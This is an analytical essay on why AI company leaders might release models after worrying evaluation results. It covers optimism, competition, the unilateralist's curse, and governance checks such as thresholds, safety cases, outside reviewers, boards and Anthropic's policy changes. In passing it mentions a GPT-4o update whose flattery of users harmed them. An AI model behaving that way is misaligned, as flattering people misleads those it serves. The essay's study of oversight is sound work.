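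A stable disposition can't easily explain why a chief executive would recall fewer products after three years in the job. However, newcomers may fix the worst faults early, leaving fewer products to recall, and chief executives who keep the job for a decade may differ from those who lose it quickly.

Chief executives have good reason to worry about blame. *CEO turnover after product-harm crises* found that companies were more likely to replace their chief executives after recalls, especially proactive recalls with extensive remedies. Executives can apparently lose their jobs for responding to bad news as customers would want.

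In the two recall studies, Wowak and colleagues treat a recall as the result of careless management, while Mayo and colleagues treat it partly as a sign of willingness to admit a fault. Both interpretations may be right for the industries studied, because companies that make ordinary consumer products face looser regulation and can more easily keep quiet about faults. The FDA requires companies to report when they first became aware of a defect, so researchers can measure the delay before a recall. For medical products, that delay averages about 90 days.

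A new chief executive of an AI company who shelves a predecessor's model may look cautious but just be able to blame the predecessor. A fairer comparison would use two leaders at the same stage of their tenure, each deciding on a model developed under their own leadership.

### Fear of falling behind

If competition is the main cause, leaders will release models they know are dangerous. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists' views, expects this and compares AI companies with car and chemical manufacturers. OpenAI warned in its Charter of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", as quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025).

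If a delay would cost the company 0.6G in lost customers, for example, the careful leader's cutoff rises to 0.32, so the leader releases at 0.31. But competition can also favour caution. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that legal liability, coordination between developers and the commercial value of reliable products can change the outcome. A developer whose customers would leave after an accident has a larger L and therefore a lower cutoff.

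Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants and asked them to choose between safe and unsafe development in each round of a race. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, while an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. But each unsafe choice also raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

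Participants chose the unsafe option about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their choices in a standard gambling task did not predict how they played. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that each person's general attitude to risk would affect their choices.

Among 338 participants, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just made one, which would raise a 50% chance of playing unsafe to about 65%. Players who were ahead tended to play more safely, though this result was only just significant in one analysis and not significant in another.

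This is fairly good evidence that the same person behaves differently as a race changes, as we would expect if competition affected behavior, but not if a fixed disposition determined it. But the researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would have played alone. It also does not rule out an effect of disposition, because a gambling task does not measure optimism or promotion focus, and people who played unsafe in the first round, before seeing any of their opponent's moves, were more likely to do so later.

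### Unfamiliarity with the danger

A leader might also dismiss a bad result without understanding what it means. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* compared AI experts by their familiarity with "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than the people in charge of them. Among those less familiar with the term, 41% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 15% of those familiar with it.

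The gap is large but based on few people. About 23% of the 111 respondents, or roughly 26 people, knew the concept fairly well or better, so the 15% represents about four of them. A single different answer would have changed that figure by about four percentage points. Only about 10% of the 1,090 people emailed responded, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more willing to take part.

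It is also unclear whether learning about AI safety makes people worry or whether people who already worry are more likely to study it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme in AI safety, and they disagreed far more strongly with the statement about turning AI off than academics or engineers did. People who already thought AI was dangerous may have chosen that career and learned its vocabulary afterward.

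The survey included a better test of cause and effect, in which each respondent read one of four short passages chosen at random. Three warned about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article that did not mention catastrophic risk. None significantly changed what people believed. This result weakens the case that people dismiss AI risks mainly because nobody has explained them, although a few minutes' reading is much less than a briefing on a specific test result.

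Unfamiliarity is an even less convincing explanation for the leaders of the largest AI companies, who discuss these dangers in public. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one researcher at such a company was impressed that its leaders knew about the worries and raised them unprompted. Leaders may still be unfamiliar with a particular fault. Before the GPT-4o update, for example, OpenAI's leaders may not have known how much harm flattery could do.

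### Evidence too weak to justify a delay

Sometimes a leader is right to launch after a bad result because the result is only weak evidence of danger. If that explains the launch, outsiders with nothing to gain should reach the same decision from the same report, and the leader should hold back the model when stronger evidence arrives. If disposition explains it, optimists and pessimists should disagree about the report, particularly when the evidence is moderately strong.

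*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) gives an example from medicine. A computer search finds a promising malaria drug but flags possible side effects. Armstrong thinks the researcher should almost certainly pass the drug on to the next stage, because drug development includes many later checks for such problems. An AI company can reasonably make the same argument about an early warning in training. The argument is much harder to make for a launch, because the public may be the next to find the problem.

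Weak evidence is not always an innocent explanation, since optimism or a deadline may have led the company to narrow its tests.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

Even if every leader weighed the evidence honestly and without bias, one of several developers might still release a dangerous model. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe situations in which any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone. For example, 19 of 20 countries might decide against spraying particles into the atmosphere to cool the planet, but if the twentieth goes ahead, the planet cools anyway. The outcome depends on whoever rates the plan most highly, even if the average opinion is correct.

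If each of N developers has a probability p of wrongly judging a bad result acceptable, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one releases is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly releasing their model (p = 0.10), the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. With ten developers, the chance is 65%.

Bostrom and colleagues stress that the curse requires neither selfishness nor a general bias toward optimism, so the leader who goes ahead is easy to misjudge. In the example, all five leaders were equally careful and one made an unlucky mistake, but an observer who studied only that leader's decision would probably conclude that the leader was reckless.

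A leader's disposition can still increase the risk. In a footnote to an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) treat optimism bias as a separate problem that increases the risk even with only one decision-maker. If four of the five developers have a 10% chance of error and an optimistic fifth has a 40% chance, the probability of at least one release rises to 61%. Replacing the optimist with a leader as careful as the others would only bring it back to 41%.

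The developers' errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because the companies use similar tests, hire from the same small group of researchers and read one another's reports. The table keeps each developer's chance of error at 10% and changes only how often all five share a judgement.

| How often all five share one judgement | Chance that at least one releases | Average number of releases when any occur |
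|---|---|---|
| Never (independent errors) | 41% | 1.2 |
| Half the time | 25% | 2.0 |
| Always | 10% | 5.0 |

Correlated errors make it less likely that any company will wrongly release a model, but when one does, more companies make the same mistake. They also reduce the benefit of a second opinion, since a leader who asks four rivals may hear the same error four times. Whatever makes the errors correlated may also make them more common. If all five companies rely on a test that gives falsely reassuring results 40% of the time, there is a 40% chance they will all release.

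A thoughtful leader can reduce the unilateralist's curse without consulting anyone. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that a leader's choice matters only if everyone else holds back, and that their restraint is evidence against the release. Suppose five equally good judges each have a 75% chance of reading a result correctly, and a release is as likely to be good as bad. If one judge reads the result favourably and knows that the other four read it unfavourably, the release has only a 1 in 28 chance of being good. The argument is more complicated if the others may be holding back out of politeness or strategy, or if the judges' errors are correlated. An overconfident leader may also lack the humility to reason this way.

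The unilateralist's curse fits AI releases imperfectly. The original analysis assumes that an action has the same value no matter who takes it, but each AI company decides about a different model with different safeguards. Within a company, the curse may cause too few releases instead of too many. If any one of five executives can block a launch, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe model, the company will hold back about 41% of its safe models.

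Bostrom and colleagues also concede that people who defied their peers have often done good, and cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access presumably would not have. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes up this point. Armstrong accepts that society often benefits from bold individuals because markets, courts and regulators correct their mistakes. He thinks the curse matters most where such correction is missing, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he names future AI as a case that combines all three.

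### Why optimists may end up running AI companies

Incentives and disposition might also be linked from the start, because people choose where to work. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people are unable to carry out a project only because they once judged it a bad idea and stopped preparing for it. Someone who thought advanced AI was too dangerous to build would probably not found an AI company, and so would not be in a position to hold back one of its models.

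Pay may strengthen this selection. Stock options are worth more to someone who expects the shares to rise, so a contract with many of them will appeal most to optimists. If half of all qualified people are optimists, and optimists are four times as likely to take such a job, 80% of those who take it will be optimists. When one leaves, the successor will probably also be an optimist. Researchers could then find that changing the chief executive made little difference, even though optimism had influenced every release.

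The interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* provide some evidence of selection. Researchers at AI companies said that "deep believers" often leave universities to join these companies. More sceptical interviewees argued instead that the need to impress investors gives companies a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do.

But people who strongly believe in AI's power are not necessarily optimistic about its safety. In the expert survey, safety researchers were more likely than academics or engineers to think existing methods could produce an AI better at science than the best human scientists, and they were also the most worried about catastrophe. AI companies may attract people who expect AI to be extremely powerful but differ widely in how dangerous they think it is. Some may join because they are frightened and think a careful developer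 should build powerful AI first.

A mildly hopeful disposition and a moderate incentive can together produce a release that neither would cause alone. Suppose competition raises the cutoff for holding a model from 0.20 to 0.30. The careful leader, whose estimate is 0.31, still holds it. A slightly more hopeful leader, who started at 0.08 instead of 0.10, reaches 0.26 after the same bad result. That leader would hold the model without competition but releases it under competition. Either a more careful leader or a less competitive market would have prevented the release, so it would be wrong to attribute it to disposition or competition alone.

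## Rules and outside reviewers that limit a leader's discretion

A company can limit a leader's freedom to release a model without knowing whether optimism, pay or competition would drive the decision. It can set the consequences of a bad evaluation result in advance, pay people to argue against the launch, or give someone else the power to stop it. But a check that restrains one kind of leader may have no effect on another.

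| Check | What it can prevent | How a leader can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold fixed before testing | Discounting a bad result, or accepting more risk once it arrives | Set the threshold too high or choose an easy test |
| Probabilities recorded before and after a result | Hiding a low starting estimate or a weak response to the result | Record convenient numbers |
| Separate team paid to argue against release | Narrow tests, softened reports and one-sided readings | Ignore the team or control its members' careers |
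| Outside evaluators | The same problems, plus blind spots that everyone at the company shares | Restrict what they see and how long they have |
| Board or regulator able to stop a release | A launch by a leader who accepts too much risk | Control the information it receives |

### Thresholds and recorded estimates

Suppose a company promises to hold any model flagged by the test in the earlier example, which flags 80% of unsafe models and 20% of safe ones. All four leaders in that example would hold a flagged model, whether they started out hopeful, discounted the result or accepted more risk. This fits the marketing experiments described earlier, in which committing in advance to a stopping rule helped managers drop a failing product.

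Whether such a rule benefits the company depends on how common unsafe models are. If 10 in 100 are unsafe, the test flags 8 unsafe models and 18 safe ones. With a gain of G from each safe release and a loss of 4G from each unsafe one, launching all 26 would gain 18G and lose 32G, so the company is right to hold them. If only 4 in 100 are unsafe, the test flags about 3 unsafe models and 19 safe ones, and launching them all would produce a net gain of about 6G. A leader might then have a good reason to override the rule, but an over-optimistic leader would give the same reason.

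Anthropic has found several of its thresholds to be wrong or unworkable. Its first policy required stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic made this threshold a checkpoint that only prompts more testing, because it no longer thought that ability justified those safeguards. It also stopped naming the decisive tests in advance, arguing that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious. Both changes may have been correct, but they gave the company more discretion.

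Thresholds can still be useful before anyone reaches them. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop better filters for content about chemical and biological weapons, because it could not otherwise have met its own standard. This is the company's own account, but the effect is plausible and doesn't depend on how a leader reads any one result.

Recording a leader's probability estimates before and after a test result lets a board question how the leader interpreted it, although the record does not prevent any decision by itself. Dividing the odds after the result by the odds before it gives the likelihood ratio the leader applied. A leader whose estimate rises from a probability of 0.10 to 0.18 applied a ratio of about 2. If the testers set the ratio at 4 before running the test, the board can ask why the leader's ratio was only half as large.

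A low starting estimate of the share of models that are unsafe is harder to challenge. Suppose a company has released 20 models and none has proved unsafe. The chance of such a record is 44% if 4% of models are unsafe, and 12% if 10% are. The record favours the lower figure, but a cautious director could still reasonably believe the higher one.

Estimates in words are harder to check than numerical ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", roughly a serious and widespread fault in a model's aims that nobody has noticed, is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support this conclusion, and each rates the fault as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent, but someone has to judge whether they are. Readers might also interpret "very unlikely" differently, one as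 1 in 20 and another as 1 in 1,000. If the cutoff for release were 1 in 100, the first would hold the model back and the second would release it.

### Searching for reasons a safety argument could fail

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes building one as an example of motivated reasoning. Developers want to show that their system is safe, so they may, for example, choose hacking tests that are unlikely to bring out a dangerous skill.

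Barrett and colleagues want developers to make the strongest case they can and don't expect them to become impartial. Other people would search for "defeaters", meaning information that undermines some part of the argument. For example, a company might claim that a successful drill shows it is ready for a real emergency. Evidence that staff might not follow the procedure in a real one would defeat that claim.

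The search has four steps:

1. The company chooses a team with varied expertise. For a case about hacking, this means at least cybersecurity experts, safety engineers and specialists in advanced AI.
2. The team regularly attacks its own argument. It can use a checklist, an automated search by AI models or a pre-mortem, in which members suppose that the safety case has failed and ask what the most likely reason would be.
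3. Experts from elsewhere in the company, who did not help build the case, look for more defeaters.
4. Outsiders, such as evaluation organisations, government agencies or independent researchers, do the same.

The team revises the argument after each round of criticism and records any doubts it cannot resolve.

The checklist includes a version of the technique psychologists call "considering the opposite." The team considers whether it has looked for evidence against its safety claim, and whether apparently reassuring evidence has another explanation. Before the GPT-4o update, the second question might have led someone to check whether users in the trial liked the model because it flattered them. Such questions could help a leader who discounts bad results, but not one who understands the danger and accepts it.

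Barrett and colleagues compare the process to a trial, in which the defence and the prosecution are both biased but correct each other. The comparison is imperfect because a judge works for neither side, whereas the chief executive of an AI company usually employs both the developers and the internal challengers and then decides between them. The marketing experiments also suggest that challengers who have absorbed the company's hopeful expectations may be little better than the people they are challenging.

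The evidence that outside review works is mostly anecdotal. In Barrett and colleagues' main example, outside reviewers of a missile defence system found that it might launch by accident. Someone involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe. This is encouraging, but one success cannot show how often such reviews miss a fault.

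The method can also expose overconfidence through arithmetic. Barrett and colleagues examined a small part of a safety case about hacking, in which seven components all had to be true. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed to be about 99.3% confident in each component, because 0.993^7 is about 0.95. A leader who was 95% confident in each component should be only about 70% confident in the conclusion.

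That calculation assumes that the components are independent, and the result would be higher if several separate arguments supported the same claim. Having 70% confidence in the argument also does not mean that the model has a 30% chance of being dangerous, since a model can be safe even if the argument for its safety fails. But a leader who sees seven reassuring scores in a summary could easily overestimate how much they prove together.

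Barrett and colleagues also asked 50 copies of an AI model to estimate how likely various defeaters were. The copies saw a summary of each other's answers and could revise their own over up to five rounds. The copies put a 66% probability on evaluators biasing their tasks under pressure. Ten repetitions of the procedure gave similar answers, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because copies of the same model may all make the same mistake.

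### Overconfident chief executives and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The best evidence that a check can restrain confident leaders comes from corporate finance. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. The act and new stock exchange rules required listed companies to have a majority of independent directors and a fully independent audit committee. Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda (2015) concluded in *Restraining Overconfident CEOs through Improved Governance* that these changes improved the decisions of overconfident chief executives.

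An earlier version of the study, Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda's *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence* (2014), gives detailed results. The researchers had about 22,000 annual observations of American companies from 1992 to 2012. They measured overconfidence by the profit in chief executives' unexercised stock options, relative to the share price. They then estimated an equation of this form:

investment = a × confidence + b × confidence × after + other factors

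The variable "after" is 1 from 2002 onwards and 0 before. The estimate of a was 1.88, so confident chief executives invested more than others before the act. The estimate of b was −1.40, so the link between confidence and investment fell to 0.48 after the act, about a quarter of its earlier strength. In a comparison of each company only with itself over time, the link fell from 1.45 to 0.54.

Companies with overconfident chief executives also became less risky after the act, and their market value and operating profits improved relative to other companies. Their takeovers did better over the long run, though investors' immediate reactions to the announcements did not change significantly. These results matter as much as the fall in spending, because the companies could have cut investment by abandoning good projects.

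The technology boom ended and many other things changed around 2002, so Banerjee and colleagues looked at companies that already had independent directors or audit committees. If the new rules caused the improvement, these companies should have changed little. Overconfident chief executives there showed no significant change except in dividends and one measure of risk. Because those companies also faced the act's harsher penalties for fraud, this result suggests that independent oversight mattered more than fear of punishment. However, the researchers could identify compliance in only about 7,500 observations, and a smaller sample makes a real change harder to detect.

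Overconfidence is also hard to separate from a rising share price, since both leave executives with valuable unexercised options. Banerjee and colleagues got similar results when they used press descriptions instead, but they had descriptions for only three years and filled in the years between. Later accounting research found that overconfident chief executives continued to manipulate reported earnings after the act, so some of the apparent improvement in profits may have come from manipulation. The fall in investment is probably the more reliable finding.

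*Executive overconfidence and securities class actions*, by Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues, found that shareholders were more likely to sue companies with overconfident executives, but that this risk fell after the act. Overconfident executives seemed to behave more moderately after a lawsuit, so legal liability may restrain them too, although only after investors have suffered a loss.

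Banerjee and colleagues treat overconfidence as fairly stable and suggest that independent directors question spending that reflects the chief executive's bias more than a real opportunity. These studies do not show that the directors made anyone less confident. An AI company's board could likewise stop an unsafe launch without changing the leader's estimate of the danger.

Directors who are good at questioning a factory's budget may not know what to ask about a test of an AI model's biology capabilities. Their interests may also differ. Wasteful investment costs shareholders money, so directors who represent shareholders have a reason to stop it. But a dangerous model could be profitable while outsiders bear most of the risk, and directors who cared only about shareholders might press a cautious chief executive to release it.

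Directors also need to make sure the tests happen. *Overconfidence, CEO selection, and corporate governance* presents a theoretical model in which overconfident chief executives spend too little on producing information. The board in the model fires chief executives who are far too confident or far too timid. If the model is right, an AI company's board should control the testing budget as well as the final decision, because an overconfident leader may leave the board with too little evidence to decide well.

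### Anthropic's replacement for its pledge to pause

Anthropic gave three main reasons for dropping its pledge to pause in February 2026:

- Its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
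- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and were giving priority to competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic also argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the world may become less safe. This is a serious argument, and a leader who accepts it could release a model without underestimating its danger. The ambiguity of the tests is a less convincing reason to drop a pledge, because a rule fixed in advance is most useful when evidence is ambiguous and a leader's disposition has the most influence. Anthropic says it has applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution in such cases.

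Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases, but these depend on its competitors. If it has a model that could automate AI research, and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is containing the risk and its own protections are weaker.

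Under the old pledge, a leader who wanted to launch had to believe that the protections were adequate. Under the new conditions, a leader can also avoid a duty to delay by believing that a rival is close behind. A leader who is pessimistic about the competition may therefore be freer to release than an optimistic one.

No outside reviewer can overrule the executives who make Anthropic's release decisions. Employees can anonymously report suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, and a board member must be able to receive any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer. This could get a warning past managers who would soften it, but it doesn't cover poor judgement that complies with the policy.

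The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy. The board must approve them, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust is only consulted. Anthropic's published history and the current policy together list eight revisions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last six months of that period. Frequent revision is reasonable when the technology changes quickly, and Anthropic publishes each version with a list of changes.

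Anthropic can also revise a standard just as it becomes binding. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, the company removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers those safeguards had to stop. It said its main concerns were misuse by large numbers of users and sabotage by AI systems, neither of which usually required an employee to steal a model. That may be a good reason, but outsiders cannot tell whether the company would have found it persuasive if the original standard had been easy to meet.

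In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's policy is a plan rather than a set of commitments, because the company can change it at any time and the public has to trust the company. He thinks the useful parts include the regular Risk Reports and the points at which particular executives, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can refuse approval. In a companion essay, he asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep. Rewriting a rule may therefore make it harder to persuade rivals to slow down later.

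The dispute is partly about what Anthropic had promised. The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* concedes that it was easy to believe the company had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One commenter replied that Anthropic employees had explicitly told them more than a dozen times that the company was bound in this way. If staff believed this too, the old policy may have restrained the company more than its wording required, and revising it may have weakened that restraint.

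Although Anthropic had dropped the pledge, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic also delayed early training of its next model by six weeks and will wait 14 days before using newly trained models for AI research. Amodei described the training delay as proactive rather than a response to a particular danger.

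Leaders may hold models back without a binding rule, but executives who choose to pause can usually also choose when to resume. Earlier in November, Anthropic activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. If the activated part was the threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic must now get an outside review of any Risk Report that covers a model meeting that threshold and withholds important safety information from the public.

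### What outsiders can see and stop

Anthropic's policy has fairly strong rules about who can carry out an outside review. Reviewers must know how evaluations can mislead, and neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The trust must approve the choice of reviewers and can request a review itself. Reviewers see almost everything in the report, and Anthropic cannot stop them from publishing criticism as long as they protect confidential information.

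A critical outside review might come too late to affect an ordinary decision. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so the chief executive and the officer may already have approved it. The review could still embarrass them and influence the next decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report.

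Anthropic also grades some of its own work. In February 2026, it set a goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic met this goal in October, nearly three months early. Defining success in advance made the result harder to exaggerate, but an outside evaluator could still check whether the comparison was fair.

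In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, though this doesn't change who makes the release decision. Embedded evaluators could notice a narrow test or a softened summary before it reaches the executives, while someone who reads only the final report would probably miss it. But they depend on the company for access, so they may hesitate to criticise it, and they can adopt a team's assumptions after months of working with it.

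Several leading AI companies have also signed a voluntary White House accord, promising to police themselves. The accord gives nobody the legal power to overrule a chief executive. Scripps News reports that Amodei wants mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations. Illinois's audit law requires outside audits, but only from 2028.

| Arrangement in December 2026 | Who decides | Who can overrule them |
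|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision at Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The policy requires no further approval |
| Anthropic decision that relies heavily on rivals' risks | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board or the trust, by refusing approval |
| Change to Anthropic's policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose it | The board; the trust only advises |
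| Release at OpenAI | Company leadership | The board's safety committee can delay it |
| Embedded evaluators at either company | The company's executives | Not the evaluators, who can examine and criticise |
| White House accord | Each company | Nobody under the accord |
| Illinois's audit law | Each company | No auditor before 2028 |

An audit that checks only whether a company followed its own procedures may not restrain an optimistic leader, even if the audit is compulsory. Anthropic already commissions such a review about once a year, and under its policy the review covers procedure rather than outcomes. A leader who consulted every required person but misjudged the danger could still pass.

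A board with a veto can catch a leader's mistakes, provided it doesn't rely on the leader's account of the evidence. Suppose an optimistic leader wrongly approves 40% of unsafe models and a more careful board wrongly approves 10%. If their errors are independent, only 4% of unsafe models get both approvals. If the directors see only the leader's summary and always accept the leader's recommendation, the figure stays at 40%. The veto will also lead the company to hold back more safe models, because either the leader or the board can stop a launch.
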